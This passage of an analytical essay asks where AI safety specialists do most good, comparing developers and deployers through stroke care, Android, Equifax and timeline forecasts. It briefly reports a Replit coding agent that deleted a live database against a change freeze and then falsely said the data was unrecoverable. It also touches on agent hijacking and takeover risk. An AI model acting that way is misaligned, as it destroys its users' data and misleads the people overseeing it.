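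Manchester opened its specialist units to all stroke patients in 2015, and the share of patients treated there rose to 86%, from 39% in 2010–12. *Impact and sustainability of centralising acute stroke services in English metropolitan areas* (Morris, Ramsay and colleagues, 2019) found that the death rate among patients at these units then fell by 1.8 percentage points more than in the rest of England. The evidence of an improvement across all Manchester's stroke patients was borderline, while London's earlier improvement lasted.

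The hospital records don't show how severe each stroke was, so the researchers can't rule out that London simply had milder cases after 2010. The fall is unlikely to be the result of more patients dying on the way to hospital and dropping out of the figures, because the average ambulance journey lengthened only from 14 to 16 minutes. Concentrating care in specialist units may also have harmed the minority of London patients treated elsewhere. The 2019 paper cites research showing that their outcomes worsened.

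Part of the benefit probably comes from the rota. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one specialist on duty at all times takes at least five people working 37 hours each. Thirty hospitals would need 150 people, but eight would need 40.

Concentration works for stroke because an ambulance can bring the patient to the specialist. Some AI safety work can be brought to a specialist just as easily. A hospital can send suspicious records from an AI agent to a specialist hundreds of miles away, or let her test a new version of its triage tool remotely. Twenty hospital groups that share 20 specialists can have four on duty at any hour, whereas most of the groups would have nobody on duty at night if each hired one. Delcourt's staffing ladder does this to a limited extent by giving the smallest organisations access to an outside reviewer.

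Other work has to be done on site. A distant specialist can't watch how nurses use an AI tool, and an AI agent that starts deleting patients' records may finish before anyone can call the specialist.

London's system also depends on people who aren't stroke specialists. Ambulance crews use a simple check of the face, arms and speech to decide whom to take to a specialist unit. Similarly, a shared AI safety team could help a hospital only if someone there noticed a tool's failures and knew to report them. Manchester's first system had a narrower rule for sending patients to specialists, and most patients never reached them. If a hospital reported only its most obvious AI failures, the safety team might never hear about most of them.

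The stroke studies therefore support a different kind of concentration from the one in the misallocation argument. London moved specialists from many hospitals to a few, not from hospitals to the companies that make stroke drugs. Its experience is a good argument for deployers sharing their experts, but it doesn't show whether the security engineer should work for the developer.

### Android and Equifax

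Cybersecurity offers an example for each side. Google changed how programmers write Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, and the change has removed many flaws before the software reaches users. Attackers broke into Equifax, a large American credit bureau, through a flaw that already had a fix.

The Android flaws are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Attackers can often use them to take control of a device. Google has been writing more of Android's new code in Rust, a programming language whose built-in checks reject most such errors before the program runs. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The usual industry figure is about 70%.

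The number of memory-safety flaws in Android also fell each year after 2019, according to ThreatDown, a security company's website. This suggests that their share did not fall only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and Google fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. An estimate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, but even the top of a 95% confidence range would be about 1.1 per million, roughly 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, and the real difference may be smaller.

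One change by Google protected everyone who received the new software, even if they knew nothing about memory. Advocates of concentration hope AI developers can protect users in the same way. But *Memory safety*, part of Android's technical documentation, explains that suppliers often customise low-level code, which makes flaws more expensive to fix and test.

Training a model to resist planted instructions also protects every customer at once, but less reliably than Rust's checks, which rule out most memory errors in advance. Training only makes a model less likely to obey a malicious instruction.

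The Equifax breach began with a flaw in Apache Struts, free software that many companies use to build websites. Its developers published a fix in March 2017, and the US government warned companies about the flaw the next day. Equifax told its staff to install the fix within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on an old website where people could dispute their credit records, and a scan for vulnerable systems missed the site. Attackers broke in that May and stayed until the end of July, taking personal data on about 147 million people. A tool meant to inspect the site's encrypted traffic wasn't working because Equifax had let a security certificate expire.

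Another expert at Apache could not have prevented the Equifax breach, because Apache had already released the fix and only Equifax could install it on its own computers. Delcourt could fairly cite the case against anyone who thinks safety work ends with the maker. But Equifax already had a security department and a rule for urgent fixes. It needed a reliable list of the software it was running and somebody to confirm that the fix was in place. That work requires careful, competent staff with enough authority, but seldom a rare specialist.

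AI systems only partly resemble Equifax's website. If a hospital uses a model over the internet, the developer can replace a faulty version for every customer without the hospital installing anything. But a hospital that runs its own copy of an open-weight model has to install fixes itself, and the copy could remain vulnerable for years.

The damage from the breach also fell mostly on the people whose data Equifax held, many of whom had never chosen to deal with the company. An organisation that doesn't bear all the harm from its failures will probably spend too little on preventing them. Deployers may therefore leave useful safety posts unfunded, even if specialists would be willing to fill them.

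### How far the analogies carry

These cases suggest judging each hazard separately. A distant expert is useful if someone can bring her the problem in time, and an expert at the maker is especially useful if one repair protects every user. A failure that spreads widely justifies more effort than one whose harm stays in one place. Applied to the hazards of AI, these features point to different places for the next specialist:

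| Hazard | Can a distant expert deal with it? | Does one repair protect everyone? | Does the harm stay local? | Where a specialist helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a dangerous model's weights | Only partly, since the developer controls the machines | No, each developer must protect its own copy | No | At the developers, especially the least secure |
| A triage tool that misjudges one group of patients | Yes, if hospitals report what happened to patients | Often, if the supplier can correct the tool | Mostly | At the supplier or a centre that hospitals share |
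| Nurses who approve rankings without reading them | Rarely, because somebody local must notice | No | Mostly | At the hospital, where a trained manager may be enough |
| Hijacking of an AI agent | Seldom quickly enough to stop it | Partly, through training the model | It depends on the agent's permissions | At the developer for the training, with competent staff at the hospital to set permissions |

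None of the cases compares the same expert at a maker and at a user, which is what the third premise of the misallocation argument is about. The bank study compares supervisors at large and small banks, and the stroke studies compare two ways of arranging hospital specialists. Android and Equifax are single examples, and neither shows what one more person would have changed. Other famous cases supporting either side would be easy to find.

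The comparisons are also weakest for the events that matter most. The stroke researchers could detect a fall of about one percentage point because they had hundreds of thousands of patients, and the bank economists had about 5,900 yearly records of banks. Researchers cannot collect thousands of cases of irreversible AI catastrophe. Even the Federal Reserve could not calculate from its records how much worse the collapse of a giant bank would be than the failure of a small one. It had to judge this when it moved supervisors to the largest banks, and anyone deciding where AI safety specialists should work has to make a similar judgement with much less evidence.

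## Whether short timelines favour concentration

Delcourt's fifth objection begins "if timelines are short", a condition that none of the four premises mentions. The condition matters because safety staff can help only if they finish their training and start work before the deadline, the date after which more safety work would come too late to change the outcome. Forecasts suggest the deadline could be two years or several decades away.

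### How near the deadline might be

One of the shortest forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, which regularly estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive. At that point, a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028, just three months after making the earlier estimate.

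The group's next update changed the dates little but explained the reasoning better. Its simplest model uses coding uplift, which measures how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

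5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

This points to about mid-2028, but the date depends heavily on today's uplift. If it is 4, the average that Anthropic's employees reported in April, the wait is 13 months. If it is 1.2, the top of the range METR found in a study, the wait is 33 months, although METR thinks its figures were too low.

Two other methods, one using AI companies' revenue and the other the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, give similar dates, which the AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging. However, the same few people guessed the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. Their forecasts also assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically possible, so a pause or a strict law would make the dates later.

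Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) puts its expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin (2026) in an 80,000 Hours interview that his median for transformative AI is 2038. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of the interview.

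These forecasts are for different milestones, which explains part of the gap. The institute's panel forecast when AI will outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an automated coder could arrive years before that. But even people forecasting similar milestones disagree by a decade or more.

### Who can be useful in two years

Short timelines make training new people less worthwhile. The table compares a two-year timeline with a ten-year one, on the assumption that a developer needs four months to recruit a senior specialist, a newcomer needs a year's training and six months to settle in, and a hospital's existing risk officer needs only a two-month course.

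| Person | Months before useful work starts | Months of work before a two-year deadline | Months of work before a ten-year deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior specialist hired by a developer | 4 | 20 | 116 |
| Newcomer to the field | 18 | 6 | 102 |
| Hospital risk officer who takes a course | 2 | 22 | 118 |

The senior specialist always has 14 more months to work before the deadline than the newcomer. With a two-year deadline, the specialist can do more than three times as much work as the newcomer, but with a ten-year deadline only 14% more. People who expect short timelines therefore have good reason to care most about where existing specialists go. Short timelines also make the shortage of senior people harder to fix.

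The example of the risk officer weakens the argument for concentration. He can do more months of work than the senior specialist because he already works at the hospital and knows its staff. A near deadline counts against training people from scratch, whoever employs them, but not against giving existing staff a short course. A month of his work may prevent far less harm than a month of hers. But the developer loses nothing if he stays at the hospital, because he couldn't learn to protect model weights in two months.

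Even with two years left, a specialist can help deployers without joining one. Suppose the security engineer delays her job at the developer by four months to write a course, and 50 risk officers then spend two months taking it. Each officer has 18 months left to apply the training, which adds up to 900 months. Writing the course is worthwhile unless a month of her work at the developer is worth more than 225 months of a trained risk officer's work.

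Training newcomers can also be worthwhile if someone is already able to supervise them. A senior researcher who spends half her time training four newcomers for 18 months loses nine months of her own work. If the deadline is two years away, each newcomer then has six months left to work, for a total of 24 months. Training them is worthwhile if a month of a newcomer's work is at least three-eighths as valuable as a month of hers, though it may not be if AI agents can soon do most junior research.

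Short timelines also make it more likely that today's leading developers will still be ahead when it matters. Forethought adds that many people in AI safety already work at or with these companies, which makes the companies more likely to adopt their ideas. That influence would probably shrink if a government project or China took the lead.

Slow institutions, however, may not be ready in time. Forethought gives recruiting school and university students and supporting politicians starting out in state office as examples of work that takes longer to have an effect. Some laws have the same problem. The European Union's duties for high-risk uses such as triage will not begin until December 2027, so if the deadline fell in late 2028, they would have applied for only about a year.

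Short timelines favour concentrating talent at developers more than in government. An official at an institute that already tests new models can be useful within two years, but someone who plans to persuade a legislature to create such an institute, then find it a budget and hire its staff, probably can't.

### Whether haste strengthens the case for deployers

Delcourt draws the opposite conclusion, because he expects organisations in a hurry to hand decisions to AI faster than they learn to supervise it. In *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, another version of his essay, he adds that longer timelines would weaken the case for distribution but not reverse it, because organisations would have more time to catch up.

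Delcourt gives a good example of people having more control over an AI system than they are competent to exercise. In July 2025 an AI coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database even though the user had ordered a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Delcourt points out that the user had relied on written instructions to restrain the agent, and neither the user nor Replit had limited what it was able to do.

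This shows that people using AI need to know how to restrict it. But the remedy came from Replit, which quickly separated live data from work in progress. One specialist at Replit could protect all its users this way, which a specialist at a single customer could not do. Replit is itself a deployer, so the example favours placing specialists at a few large deployers and relying on ordinary competence at the rest.

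Delcourt's reply shows that deployers have a greater need for safety competence, but not that the next specialist would do more good there. In the first worked example, even after developers have hired 1,000 people, the next specialist removes two and a half times as much harm at a developer as at a deployer. Haste would have to multiply the harm at deployers by two and a half, and leave the harm at developers unchanged, before the next specialist should go to a deployer.

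Developers are in a hurry too, and Delcourt accepts that they may also give AI too much control. Haste can make safety staff less effective as well. In the earlier triage example, the engineer needed nearly five months of records to show that the tool was missing urgent patients in one group. If the hospital's managers intend to replace most of the triage nurses within two months, she won't have the evidence in time to stop them. If haste doubles both the harm at deployers and the number of staff needed to halve it, the first specialist there removes as much harm as they would have without the haste.

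Short timelines also leave organisations less time to hand over control to AI. If they hurried and transferred 8% of their important decisions to AI each year, they would have transferred 16% by a two-year deadline. At an unhurried 4% a year, they would have transferred 40% by a ten-year deadline. Forethought expects fairly little use of AI outside the software industry if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. Many large companies already let AI agents answer their customers, but this gives AI far less control than running the company would.

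The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe also takes time. If deployers can help prevent it, they have far more opportunity to do so over twenty years than over two. The best long-run case for spreading talent out therefore seems to get stronger as timelines lengthen, which is the opposite of Delcourt's reply.

Delcourt's argument is stronger for harm that happens before any deadline. A badly supervised tool's mistake next year will harm a patient whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2050, and a hospital in a hurry will probably make more such mistakes. Even so, he wants some talent for the developers and "a lot of talent" for everyone else. An advocate of concentration could accept that split if most of the second group were retrained risk officers.

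### Forethought's estimates of leverage

People who favour short-timeline work often argue that it has more leverage, meaning it would achieve more if its assumed date turned out to be right. Leverage doesn't depend on how likely that date is. Forethought compares the leverage of work in its 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios.

One way to estimate the value of work to prevent an AI takeover is to multiply how much the work reduces the risk of a takeover by how good the future would be without one. If timelines are short, there is probably more risk to reduce and fewer people working on it. But preventing a takeover achieves less if the future is likely to go badly for some other reason.

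Two contributors estimated the second quantity by multiplying four probabilities. These are the chances that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe does lasting damage, that people with good enough values have influence, and that they then reason and cooperate well enough to act on those values. One contributor's figures were:

2027: 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21

2035: 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 ≈ 0.27

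On these figures, the future is worth about 30% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, or about 50% more on the other contributor's figures. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have more leverage there. The values differ mainly because very fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power.

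The contributors also rate 2035 above 2045, by 55% to 90%, mostly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence later. The 90% figure seems to contain an arithmetic error, because the four probabilities behind it multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note. Correcting this reduces the figure to about 75%.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet the 30–50% threshold, so they should focus on short timelines. Funders probably don't meet it, because if AI research is automated by the end of 2027, the field will have plenty of money but too few people to spend it on and little time to start new projects. Longer timelines would give funders time to build organisations and perhaps to pay for large amounts of AI labour that people can still control.

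Only the security engineer, not the newcomer, is in the first group, which fits the training example. But Forethought compares dates rather than employers, so its estimates would apply equally to an engineer at a developer and an official at a government institute. It also finds that work to improve a future without a takeover has the most leverage if the wait is more than ten years. That category probably includes work at deployers to keep people in charge of important decisions.

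These numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. The contributors describe several of the inputs as "illegible guesses". They initially expected the future to look best under long timelines, and they think that doing the exercise on a different day could easily have ranked short timelines first. They see the reminder to count both quantities as their main contribution.

### Which work to do first

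In his earlier essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord explains why the same work can be worth more in one decade than in another. He observes that we see the distant future less clearly than the near future, so someone who spends ten years on a distant danger may find that she chose the wrong danger or the wrong solution, or that others would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

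Other kinds of work are better done early, including finding out whether the field is heading in the wrong direction, learning lasting skills, and recruiting people who will recruit others. Some research also has to begin early because each stage depends on the one before. Ord was least sure about this last reason, and didn't know how many years early such research needs to start.

When he wrote this, AI researchers typically expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. He recommended spending the next decade, which is now over, mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks for later. Anyone who now expects human-level AI within a few years can use his argument to justify direct work on today's models, because those models are no longer distant and growth has less time to produce results.

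Ord later added a point from Owen Cotton-Barratt that favours acting early even if the deadline is probably far away. If the field is growing, far fewer people will have worked on the problem by an early deadline than by a late one. A field that does 1,000 person-years of work this year and grows by 25% annually will have done 2,250 person-years by a two-year deadline and about 33,000 by a ten-year one. An extra person-year of work now is therefore about 15 times as large a share of the total if the deadline is in two years rather than ten, and it will achieve more if returns diminish.

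In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) warns against planning for one date. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for AI arriving soon, but that people already working on AI safety may be doing too few projects that take five years or more. For example, writing a book that influences policy takes about five years. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the project keeps 80% of its expected value.

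One commenter agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should still do work aimed at short timelines. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five. They expected work aimed at an early date to transfer well if the date turned out to be later, and to do little harm. They thought work aimed at a late date was usually less useful if AI came early.

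The claim about transfer is plausible for the engineer. If she secures a developer's computers against an early threat, the defences will still be useful in five years, provided the company still matters and keeps them up to date. By contrast, a plan that takes 15 years to produce a senior regulator achieves little if the deadline is in 2028. But early work can displace work that would have mattered later. If every senior researcher moves to a developer and stops teaching, the field will have fewer experts in 2036.

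Another commenter doubted that short-timeline work does so little harm, arguing that companies such as Anthropic use the prospect of early AI to justify building it themselves, and so make it arrive sooner. That worry hardly applies to guarding model weights or to the risk officer's course. The course is also useful whether timelines are short or long, since a hospital that learns to restrict an AI agent this year can use the same skill in ten years.

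### Choosing a post without knowing the date

The engineer can compare the posts without knowing when the deadline will be. She needs to estimate what she would achieve in each post by an early date and by a late one, then weight each estimate by how likely that date is.

Say that a month of her work prevents one unit of harm at either the developer or the government institute. The developer can use her after four months, but the institute needs twelve because of security checks and the time it takes to learn how officials make decisions. If the deadline is ten years away, there is also an even chance that another company overtakes the developer and makes her work there worthless. Her expected results are:

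| Post | Two-year deadline | Ten-year deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20 | 58 |
| Government institute | 12 | 108 |

If p is the chance of the two-year deadline, the developer is the better choice when 8 × p is more than 50 × (1 − p), which requires p to be above 86%. Cotton-Barratt's point could lower this threshold. If work before the early deadline is worth 15 times as much because so few people will have contributed by then, the threshold falls to about 29%. The commenter who favours short timelines would put p just below that, and Ord would put it well below.

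The hospital can recruit her as quickly as the developer can, so she would work there for 20 months if the deadline is two years away and 116 months if it is ten. To match the developer, a month of her work at the hospital would have to prevent as much harm as a month at the developer with the two-year deadline, but only half as much with the ten-year one. On these figures, short timelines favour concentration, but only because today's developers might not keep their lead.

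However, she might be able to move to whichever developer takes the lead. If she loses four months by moving, her ten-year result rises from 58 to an average of 114, and the developer beats the institute at both dates. The hospital also no longer benefits much from a later deadline. Her ability to move therefore matters as much as the forecast. A rival American company would probably hire her, but a Chinese company or a secret government project might not.

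The risk officer's course is the easiest of these choices to reverse, because it takes only two months and he keeps his job. The engineer could probably leave a developer for a hospital at any time. Returning would be harder after several years, because her knowledge of frontier systems would be out of date. Moving from a developer to an evaluator or a government is easier if she has sold her shares.

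Joining a developer could also change what she wants, as critics of these companies warn. In another forum discussion, someone considering such a job replied that changing one's mind through good discussions with colleagues is different from being swayed by the salary. She would find it hard to tell which had happened to her, so before starting she could write down what would make her leave.

Slow projects are also hard to reverse, because someone who abandons a doctorate or a government career halfway may have little to show for it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that such a project can still be the best choice. Even if the chance of AI arriving first halves its expected value, a project with ten times the impact of the alternative is still five times as good. He says a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if the deadline were two years away,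 but might be the most important project if it were ten.

Ord recommends that the field prepare for every plausible arrival date of advanced AI while each person specialises. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution shouldn't give it up because advanced AI might arrive first. This is more practical than moving people whenever the forecasts change. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half in three months, which is as long as it takes to train a newcomer and settle them into a job.
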